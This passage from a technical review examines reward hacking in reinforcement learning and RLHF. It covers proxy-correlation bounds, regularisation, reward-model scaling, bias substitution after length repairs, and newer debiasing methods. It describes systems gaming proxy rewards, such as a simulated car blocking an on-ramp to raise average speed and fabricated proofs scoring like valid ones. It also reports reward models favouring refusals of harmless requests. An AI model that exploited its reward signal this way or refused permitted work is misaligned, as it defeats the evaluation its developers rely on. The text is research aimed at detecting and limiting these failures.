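Tests made up of conflicting pairs have a different limitation. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected pairs from a public chatbot comparison site in which people preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Every mistake on this set favours the longer answer, whatever the cause, so a low score would not prove that length caused the mistakes. Proving that would also require a much higher score on a matching set in which people preferred the longer answer.

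Scores near 50% are the hardest to interpret. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on the hard setting of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style, and presents this as evidence that they rely on style. Chat-trained explicit models also scored close to chance, at 51.3%, on one of the maths tests. If the chat comparisons seldom depended on whether a calculation was right, this may be the closest example of something valuable beginning to vary. The score fits the previous section's prediction that errors in such a case would have no clear direction. But a model that always chose the longer solution would also score 50% if length were unrelated to correctness, even though all its errors would favour length.

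## What happens when a system is optimised against its own evaluation?

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the answers that a reward model compared. During training, the system produces the answers itself and is pushed towards whatever scores well. How much harm this does depends on how good the evaluation was at the start and how far the system moves from the cases the evaluation was fitted to, both of which can be quantified.

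### Why search finds the cases where cue and value part

*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, describes a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share a motorway and its on-ramp with simulated human drivers. The designers want short commutes, so the true reward is the negative of the average commute time. The proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. With human drivers, the two rewards rise together because people arrive sooner when traffic moves faster.

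A system trained only on average speed learned to stop an automated car on the on-ramp so that it never merged. The cars behind it were stuck, but the cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down to let anyone in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 18 cars are on the motorway at 60 km/h and two are on the ramp at 30 km/h, for an average of 57 km/h. If the first ramp car stops for good and blocks the second, and the motorway cars speed up to 80 km/h, the average rises to 72 km/h even though the two ramp cars will never arrive.

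Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a test on ordinary traffic would contain almost no pairs of situations in which the faster one is worse, and speed would look like an excellent cue. A search can arrive at stopping on the ramp without any intention to cheat, just by trying many ways of driving and keeping those with the highest average speed.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why strong search tends to end up in such places. An evaluation compresses a complicated judgment into one number, so very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. The fabricated proof is usually easier to produce. Strong search also leads to kinds of output that were rare in the evaluation's training data, so training did little to correct the evaluation's mistakes on them. This account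 fits the traffic example, but it doesn't establish how much search is too much.

### What counts as a good proxy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan judge a proxy by its correlation with the true reward among the base policy's cases. A case is a state together with the action taken in it. For a chatbot, it is a prompt together with an answer. Let R be the true reward of a case and P its proxy reward. Let J(π, R) be the average true reward under a policy π, with later steps counting for less, and let σ_R and σ_P be the standard deviations of the two rewards among the base policy's cases. The proxy is r-correlated if r is positive and

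average of [(P − J(base, P)) / σ_P] × [(R − J(base, R)) / σ_R] = r,

where the average is over the base policy's cases. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient.

In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward because otherwise the true reward with its sign reversed would count as a hacked proxy, although nobody would have chosen it as a proxy. The base policy provides the threshold needed to distinguish hacking from a merely mediocre result.

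A reward model can meet this definition just by being accurate on familiar cases. *Correlated Proxies* proves that if the model's average squared error is at most a share ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. An error of 10% of the variance therefore guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9. However, this error is measured against the true reward, not against annotators' choices.

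The definition doesn't limit the proxy's errors in cases that the base policy never produces. This is realistic, but it means that a high correlation alone guarantees nothing about a policy that has moved far from the base policy.

### How much true gain a proxy gain guarantees

Theorem 5.1 of *Correlated Proxies* connects the two rewards through the distance the policy has moved:

G_R ≥ (1/r) × [G_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

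- G_R is the true gain, J(π, R) − J(base, R), divided by σ_R.
- G_P is the proxy gain, J(π, P) − J(base, P), divided by σ_P.
- r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy.
- χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the trained policy and the base policy. For each case, divide its frequency under the trained policy by its frequency under the base policy and subtract 1. The divergence is the average of the results over the trained policy's cases.

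If a policy keeps only a share q of the base policy's cases, in their old proportions, each remaining case becomes 1/q times as frequent, and χ² is 1/q − 1. This is 1 if the policy keeps half of the cases and 9 if it keeps a tenth. The theorem applies only if the base policy could also produce every case that the trained policy produces.

To prove this, we express both rewards in standard deviations from their means under the base policy, and write the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base policy. The remainder can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest must be r times the true gain.

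With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, 1 − r² is 0.19, and at a divergence of 1 the guaranteed true gain is (1 − 0.44) / 0.9, or about 0.63 standard deviations. The guaranteed gain shrinks as the policy diverges further, and there is no guarantee above a divergence of 1 / 0.19, or about 5.3. By the same inequality, a proxy gain of one standard deviation requires a divergence of at least 1, so 0.63 is the largest true gain the theorem can guarantee for that proxy gain. Other correlations give very different results.

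| Correlation | Guaranteed true gain at χ² = 1 | Guarantee gone above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | χ² = 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | χ² = 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | χ² = 50 |

Beyond these limits, the theorem neither rules out a loss nor predicts one. Drawing n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one shows how wide the gap between the limits and an actual loss can be. If scores never tie, this method has a divergence of (n − 1)² / (2n − 1). The next table shows figures calculated by applying the theorem to this method, rather than experimental results, assuming a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed scores.

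| Answers drawn | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if both rewards are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 1.38 |
| 50 | 24.3 | 2.25 | 0.11 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 49.3 | 2.51 | −0.61 | 2.26 |

The last two columns have the same correlation but differ because of the rare answers with the highest scores. In the jointly normal case, these answers are as good as the overall trend suggests, while the guarantee must also cover cases where they are much worse. A correlation measured over all the base policy's answers gives little information about them because they are so few.

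### Holding the policy close to its starting point

The theorem suggests a way to train. Instead of maximising the proxy reward alone, developers can maximise

J(π, P) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_P × √(1 − r²).

This is regularisation towards the base policy, since the penalty grows as the policy moves away from it. The base policy has no proxy gain and no divergence, so its guaranteed gain is zero. A policy that truly maximises the guarantee therefore can't be worse than the base policy, but it may not be better. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation between 0 and 1 there is an environment in which some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, yet no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero.

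Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the natural logarithm of the same frequency ratio. An answer that has become 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base policy contributes about 7 to the KL average and 999 to the chi-squared average. A KL penalty therefore penalises a policy much less for settling on a few outputs that used to be very rare.

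The standard penalty also compares actions, not the situations they lead to. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy penalises the cost of insulin, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, no penalty on action differences alone can guarantee an improvement. Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but the two can differ for an agent that uses tools over many steps.

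They tested these penalties in five environments. Three came from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*: the traffic simulator, the glucose simulator and a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes but gets a high proxy reward for standing at a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. In the fifth, they trained a small chatbot on a reward model with 70 million parameters and used one with 8 billion as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

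| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on cases | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

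The proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under every base policy, yet training on the proxy alone ended well below the base policy all five times. The chi-squared penalty prevented this in every environment. In traffic and glucose it closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, but it closed only 11% in the pandemic simulator, where the proxy omits political cost. The penalty keeps the policy from exploiting that omission, but it can't add the missing cost to the proxy.

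Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported these results for the one with the highest true reward. Developers can't choose a strength this way when the true reward is unknown. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a median of −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty.

With the chatbot, the chi-squared penalty gave more consistent results than the KL penalty. A separate language model compared the trained chatbots' answers with the base policy's. It chose the trained chatbot's answers in 52% to 54% of comparisons across the five chi-squared runs, and in 12% to 54% across the five KL runs.

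### Training against the worst plausible reward

The theorem has to hold for every true reward with the given correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived the least favourable of these rewards for any given policy and trained policies to do as well as possible under it. Their method, called max-min, leads to a tighter guarantee:

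G_R ≥ r × G_P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G_P²).

Part of the policy's movement is towards higher proxy scores, and the formula subtracts that part from the divergence. Only the remaining movement can hide a loss. In the worked case, this raises the guaranteed gain at a divergence of 1 from 0.63 to 0.9. Both guarantees still end at a divergence of about 5.3, so the new one is stronger within the old range but doesn't extend it.

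Liu and colleagues compared max-min with Laidlaw's chi-squared penalty in the same five environments. The worst-case columns show the gain over the base policy, in standard deviations, under the least favourable reward. They exclude cases known to be absent from the base policy's behaviour. The other columns use the true reward. The policies come from new training runs, so the figures differ from those in the previous table.

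| Environment | Worst case, penalty | Worst case, max-min | True reward, base policy | True reward, penalty | True reward, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose (thousands, true reward only) | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Chatbot | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
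| Tomatoes | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

Max-min had the better worst case in every environment, but it earned less true reward in the traffic, chatbot and tomato environments. There, it gave up some true reward to guard against rewards that could have been the true one but weren't.

All the worst-case figures are negative, while the base policy scores zero on this measure. So none of these training runs found the best policy by the max-min criterion, and none of the trained policies was guaranteed to improve on the base policy at the correlation assumed for it. Most of them improved on it anyway, because the true reward was more favourable than the worst-case one.

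Nobody can calculate the divergence directly in a large environment, so both methods guard against errors in one learned evaluation by relying on a second. They estimate the divergence with another network, which learns to tell the trained policy's cases from the base policy's. According to Liu and colleagues, the original version of Laidlaw's method trained this network too little, so the policy still visited some situations that were almost absent from the base policy's behaviour.

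Developers also have to supply the correlation, and there is no established way to choose it when the true reward is unknown. In the traffic experiment, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and max-min beat the base policy only at 0.3 and 0.4. They suggest estimating the correlation from a sample of cases with known true rewards, then using the low end of the confidence interval. With 100 cases and an estimate of 0.9, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93. Using the low end, the guarantee for a proxy gain of one standard deviation no longer holds above a divergence of about 3.7, compared with 5.3 for the estimate itself.

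### How much optimisation the data can support

The guarantees above assume a given proxy, but developers can usually improve a reward model by collecting more comparisons. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied how far a policy can be optimised before a learned proxy fails. They replaced human annotators with a fixed reward model, called the gold model, and trained proxy reward models on its choices. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises their result that the gold reward first rose as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy and later fell. Gao's group also varied the number of comparisons but found no simple rule for its effect.

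Aouad and colleagues derived such a rule from a simple model. Every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Developers have M comparisons between answers, and the policy may move away from the base policy by a KL divergence of at most K. The greatest possible gain is then roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, log M)).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, and there is a separate argument for each.

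A standard inequality implies that a policy with a divergence of K can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). The size of this limit is plausible because choosing the best of N answers gives a similar one. Its divergence is close to log N − 1 when N is large, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

M sets a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the expected quality of any other answer is just the average. Even with perfect knowledge of those 2M answers, a policy can do no better than pick the best of 2M draws. If only a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the policy has about 2pM to choose from. The exact limit is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

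Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this upper limit. Developers could take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked answer that is relevant to the prompt. Since log √M is half of log M, the gain is about √2 times smaller than the limit when M is large. Noisy comparisons lead to the same rule, because with enough of them, the share an answer wins reveals its approximate rank.

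The rule also implies that optimisation should stop when K reaches about log(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, that limit rises by log 10, or 2.3, which is enough to choose among about ten times as many answers.

To test the effect of M, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, and the gold model judged them in 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward it reached.

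For the smallest proxy with noiseless comparisons, the predicted curve, based on √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Curves based on √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%, but one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't separate the predicted rule from a slightly steeper one. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better by a small but statistically significant margin when the comparisons were noiseless. When the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the labels, the predicted curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. The gold rewards were not exactly normal, so the rule seems to tolerate some departure from the model.

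If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase adds about 9%. Doubling the gain at 30,000 comparisons would require quadrupling log M, which would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. These figures assume p = 1 and ignore the constant in the fitted curves. With p = 0.01, the first tenfold increase would add about 18%.

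The experiment increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it doesn't show the effect of adding comparisons to the same prompts. The researchers also needed the gold model to find the peak. Without it, a developer who stops too early or too late would gain less than the curve suggests.

### Errors the scaling model assumes away

In the model, the proxy for each answer is its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Its errors cancel out on average, however strongly the policy selects for it. Further optimisation can therefore stop helping, but it can't lower gold reward on average. This explains why gains level off, but not why gold reward later falls. The fall could come from an error that grows with some feature of the answers, such as the cue omitted from the two-cue model, or from errors that are especially large for rare answers. A real reward model,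 trained in the ordinary way, may have both faults.

More comparisons of the same kind would reduce random errors, but not a preference the proxy has learned from the people or models making the comparisons, such as a preference for flattery.

Gold models hide this kind of error. A proxy trained on a gold model's choices also learns any preference in which the gold model differs from people. If a gold model shares the preference for jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in reward models, an experiment will record a policy's growing use of jargon as a gain. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a chatbot directly on their 8-billion-parameter "true" reward, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. Such experiments measure losses relative to the gold model, and losses relative to people could be larger.

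Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work. Their systems selected or reweighted answers that an ordinary chatbot had already written. An answer the chatbot would write less than once in 100,000 attempts would probably never appear among 8,192 answers, however highly the proxy scored it. Training can make such an answer common, as it did with the car that stops on the ramp.

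## Does removing a misleading cue repair the evaluation?

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't remove a preference that the labels contain, so developers often try to remove the misleading cue directly. They may subtract points for length, for example, or train the reward model so that its scores no longer rise with length. This is difficult because cues are often correlated with each other.

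Suppose a score is the sum of two cues, length and confident tone, which each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.6. If developers hide length from the model and refit it to the same scores, the weight on tone rises from 1 to 1.6, because tone now also stands in for length. The refitted model still explains 80% of the variance in the old scores, so it loses little accuracy as long as the two cues keep occurring together. But a system that optimises the score can change tone without changing length, and it now gains 1.6 points per unit of tone instead of 1.

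*Reward Bias Substitution*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, cites a 2023 finding from image recognition by Zhiheng Li and colleagues that reducing a classifier's reliance on one labelled shortcut increased its reliance on another, unlabelled one. Lamparth's group argues that the same happens when developers repair a reward model and then train a policy on it.

### What subtracting a cue does

Lamparth and colleagues start with a simple repair. Choose a list of features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as length and confidence, and find the weights g₁, g₂ and so on with which a weighted sum of them best approximates the reward model's score. Then subtract the unwanted feature's share:

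repaired score = old score − gᵢφᵢ.

The weights come from a set of cases called the audit distribution. On those cases, the repaired score has a weight of exactly zero on feature i and unchanged weights on the other features, so a check of feature i on the same cases will always pass. The check can fail on the different cases that the trained policy produces.

The other cues can move even though their weights stay the same. If the features of the base policy's answers are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and training includes a KL penalty of strength β, the policy's average confidence shifts by

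(weight on confidence + ρ × weight on length) / β,

where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the base policy's answers. Suppose ρ is −0.5, because hedging makes answers longer. If the weight on length was 1 and β is 1, subtracting length raises average confidence by half a standard deviation. The old reward for length had been encouraging hedges, and the repair removed that encouragement.

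Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by comparing the policy trained on the repaired score with the one trained on the old score.

| True reward | Other misleading cues unchanged | Some other misleading cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

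The right-hand column includes changes in either direction, so a repair that also makes the policy less overconfident would count as contaminated, even though that side effect is beneficial.

The class can also depend on the audit distribution. In one simulation, the score included the square of the unwanted feature, so the feature's estimated weight depended on where the audit cases were centred. When they were centred on −1.5, the estimate was −1.40 and the repair raised true reward by 0.14. When they were centred on 0, the estimate was 1.00 and the repair lowered true reward by 0.10.

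### Why test scores can't certify a repair

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the audit distribution alone can distinguish a successful repair from a contaminated success, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every audit case.

In the proof, the old score is length + confidence + quality, and the true reward is quality alone. The three features are independent in the audit cases, so the repaired score is confidence + quality. The four base policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. The changes below are for β = 1.

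| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit cases and both scores are the same in all four rows, so every audit statistic is the same too, including ranking accuracy and correlation with the true reward. Confidence falls in the rows labelled contaminated success and harmful substitution. It would rise if the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5 instead of 0.5, and the rest of the proof would still hold.

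The proof depends on the audit cases not coming from the base policy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that if the cases are the base policy's answers and β is known, developers can reweight them to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the base policy rarely produces, and the guarantees in the previous section stop holding under the same condition.

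Test scores can still be informative even if the theorem holds. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues review, Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against each. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policies' performance when the policies were optimised by selecting the best of several answers, and 0.61 when they were trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment used other reward models to measure performance. A high test score is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a reward model will work.

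### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scoring its answers. The training method, GRPO, draws several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted λ points from each score for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At each setting, they did four training runs of 600 steps with different random seeds.

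| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Confidence as a guide to correctness (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
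| Correct answers abandoned when a user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

AUROC is the probability that the chatbot states more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is therefore close to the cue validity of stated confidence. At λ = 8, the penalty made the chatbot more confident but made its confidence less informative. A developer who had checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that shortening the answers had done no harm.

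Training without a penalty barely changed confidence or open-ended accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less certain that pressure moved from length to confidence. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. The penalty might have harmed the chatbot's recall of facts and had little effect on its habit of claiming about 80% confidence, which would be closer to overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained chatbot's more confident answers, though they cite other studies in which reward models did score confident wording higher.

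The strength of the penalty, λ, also matters. Lamparth and colleagues chose it without estimating how much the reward model overvalued length, and unpenalised training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as before training, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were not statistically significant. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, where answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment shows that a strong penalty on one cue can do harm that common tests miss, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of removing only the bias that was there. It also covers only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the 95% interval for open-ended accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 29% to 52%.

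### Published repairs under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published repairs for length bias on five reward models. Each model chose the best of 64 answers that a small chatbot had written to the same prompt.

One repair, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of score against length across all the answers and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of general chat prompts, this lowered the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The second result is the relevant one for selection, which compares only answers to the same prompt. For three of the five models, the correlation within prompts changed from positive to negative, so a preference for longer answers became a preference for shorter ones.

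The repairs mostly had small effects on answer quality. After adjusting for length, answers chosen by the repaired models beat those chosen by the original models in 48.2% to 51.2% of comparisons. The largest loss was on the GSM8K maths problems, where the share of correct answers among one model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The other repair, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long from short answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, it brought the correlation with length within prompts closer to zero for all five models. Four models chose better answers afterwards, winning 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons, while the fifth won 46.2%. Fein and Lamparth worked on both this repair and the retest, so an independent comparison would be useful. The retest did not track confidence or other cues, so it can show that a repair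 failed but not that the fault moved elsewhere.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on repairing biases in preference learning. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for the two repairs just described comes from the retest. Another 12 reported better results from the optimised policy but did not measure enough other cues to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 either did not measure the repair's effect on the policy's true reward or did not separate that effect from those of other changes. None of the 30 gave all the evidence needed to certify a successful repair, and none measured the optimised policy's confidence.

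This standard is demanding, and a repair that falls short of it has not necessarily failed. Twelve repairs improved results, which is some evidence that repairs often help, but several of them also had measured drawbacks. One reward model's accuracy on the reasoning questions in RewardBench fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, and another chose refusals of harmless requests slightly more often. One version of a third repair lowered a policy's accuracy on a film-review task by up to 21 points, though a failed training run may explain that. The survey mainly shows that little is known about the side effects of repairs.

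### Repairs that don't target a single cue

Some newer methods try to avoid substitution by separating what makes an answer good from everything else, without correcting for each cue separately. An early example is RRM, which Tianqi Liu and colleagues published in 2025. It adds training pairs in which one answer was written for a different prompt and labels that answer the loser. Length and polish can't explain these labels, because the misplaced answers are, on average, as long and polished as the relevant ones. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, a policy trained with this reward model won 52.5% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval, up from 33.5% with an ordinary reward model, and wrote shorter answers. Length was the only cue Liu's group tracked in the policy.

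In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. Only the part they call causal is used to compute the score. A second predictor estimates people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the representation to make that predictor fail. Another training term limits how much information the causal part can hold, and a further one requires the two parts together to reproduce the original representation, so that information moves between them instead of being lost.

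Yang and colleagues tested the method, CausalRM, on maths problems and open-ended dialogue, using base models with 7 billion parameters. The tests included data sets other than the training source and policies trained by reinforcement learning against the reward model. They report more accurate reward models, better policies than those trained with competing methods, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

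The training objective relies only on preference labels, so it cannot ensure that the part called "causal" is actually causal. If annotators often choose longer answers, the objective favours keeping length in the causal part, and the second predictor pushes length out of the non-causal part. The limit on information should remove cues that predict preferences weakly, such as jargon in the Skywork data, but it cannot single out a misleading cue that predicts them well. This is an inference from the objective, and the reported drop in sensitivity to length suggests that the method works better in practice than the inference implies.

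**Intent reconstruction.** Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, begin with the idea that a relevant answer should reveal what the question was. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from an answer, using 20,000 prompts with four answers each. What the four answers share is mostly the prompt's intent, while their differences in style tend to average out. The reconstruction error s then enters the Bradley-Terry formula, which fits

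r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k × [s(chosen) − s(rejected)]

to people's choices, where k is a positive constant. Since the sum has to explain the same choices as before, the learned score r becomes the ordinary score minus k × s, and answers that reveal less about the prompt get lower scores.

The decoder ranked an original answer above a longer or more sycophantic rewrite in 87.7% of 300 pairs. It ranked answers people had chosen above those they had rejected only 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. Its error therefore measures relevance separately from the other qualities people value. Adding this measure to a reward model with 9 billion parameters raised its RewardBench score from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM. Its score on the safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, probably because a refusal contains little information about the request.

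Lu and colleagues also used the reward model to choose among eight answers to each prompt. The length-controlled win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the ordinary win rate stayed at 41.0%. Choosing among eight answers is only mild optimisation. Stronger training might expose a new fault, because the question is very easy to reconstruct from an answer that merely restates it. Lu and colleagues warn that the method may reward answers that are on topic but false.

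In tie-based training, developers add pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in a misleading feature, and label each answer the winner half the time. List formatting, for example, had a validity of 65.5% in the Skywork data, which gives it a weight of 0.64 in the one-cue formula. If developers add one tie for every original pair that differed in list formatting, its validity falls to 57.8% and its weight to 0.31. With nine ties for every such pair, the weight falls to 0.06. Cues to quality keep their influence because they don't differ within a tie.

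According to *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), reliance on a misleading feature persists even with unlimited data if the feature is more common among winners or correlated with real differences in quality. Ties have neither property.

Some ties have much more effect than others. If the model already scores both answers equally, training on the tie changes nothing. Moya and colleagues assume a policy based on a weighted sum of features and normally distributed differences between tied answers. They derive that the expected reduction in reliance from a tie is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the two scores. Under these assumptions, a tie with a gap of 2 is expected to reduce reliance about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5. Choosing ties by this gap requires only scoring the answers.

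Moya and colleagues trained policies on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and tested weighted-sum policies, neural networks and language models. Selected ties reduced reliance on misleading cues about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ties. For neural models, they estimated reliance from the squared score gap on a separate set of ties. That measure applies to the optimised policy, but it uses prepared pairs, so it can't show which cues appear in the answers the policy writes.

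Ties also protect against only the features that vary within them. If developers vary length but not tone, refitting can transfer some of length's weight to tone, as in the example at the start of this section.

### How to test a repair

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing every repair on the answers of an optimised policy. Developers should use both the old and the repaired reward model to select or train policies, starting from at least two base policies, and compare the results. They should report changes in true reward and in cues the repair did not target, including length, confidence and sycophancy. The judge of true reward should not share the reward model's criteria.

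If true reward falls after the cue is removed, developers can try subtracting only part of its estimated weight. If some partial correction yields more true reward than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the cue probably carried real information about quality, and removing it will always lower true reward.

The spread of the scores needs reporting as well. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but a policy trained with the same KL penalty will behave as if the penalty had doubled. A repair that shrinks the scores can therefore seem to remove a bias just by making the policy change less during training.

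These tests require a measure of true reward, which developers often don't have. Without one, they can still detect changes in other cues by counting hedges, refusals and words in the policy's answers, but they can't tell from these counts whether the changes did harm.

Evaluators also have to know which faults to look for. In 2025, Yuchun Miao and colleagues retested a length penalty with other chatbots and a different reward model, and answer quality still declined late in training. The remaining fault they identified was excessive refusal, which a check limited to length, confidence and sycophancy could have missed.

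## When does a value function mislead the system that relies on it?

Unlike a reward model, which scores an output by its features, a value function scores a situation by what usually follows from it, so its score is also a forecast. That forecast can become wrong even if the situation looks exactly as it did in training and the system detects every cue correctly.

### A forecast that goes stale

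Most methods for learning a value function rest on an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. It defines the value of each state through the value of the next one:

V(s) = average of [r + γV(s′)],

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. The average covers everything that might happen next, given how the agent behaves. A stored value can therefore become wrong if the rewards change, if the world responds differently to actions, or if the agent itself behaves differently later.

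Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot across a bridge to a customer. Delivery earns a reward of 10 and ends the trip, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The customer's door then has a value of 10, the bridge 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the depot 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The table gives the true values after three changes.

| | Depot | Bridge | Customer's door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values as learned | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
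| Delivery now pays 5 | 4.05 | 4.5 | 5 |
| A closed gate on the bridge ends half of all trips | 4.05 | 4.5 | 10 |
| New safety software makes the robot give up at the bridge half the time | 4.05 | 4.5 | 10 |

A reward model that scores a delivery at 10 would be wrong only after the first change. The depot's stored value of 8.1 is wrong by the same amount after each of the three changes, although nothing at the depot looks different. If the robot could earn 6 by doing another job at the depot, it should now stay there. It still sets out, because 8.1 is more than 6, and on average earns 1.95 less per trip than it would by staying.

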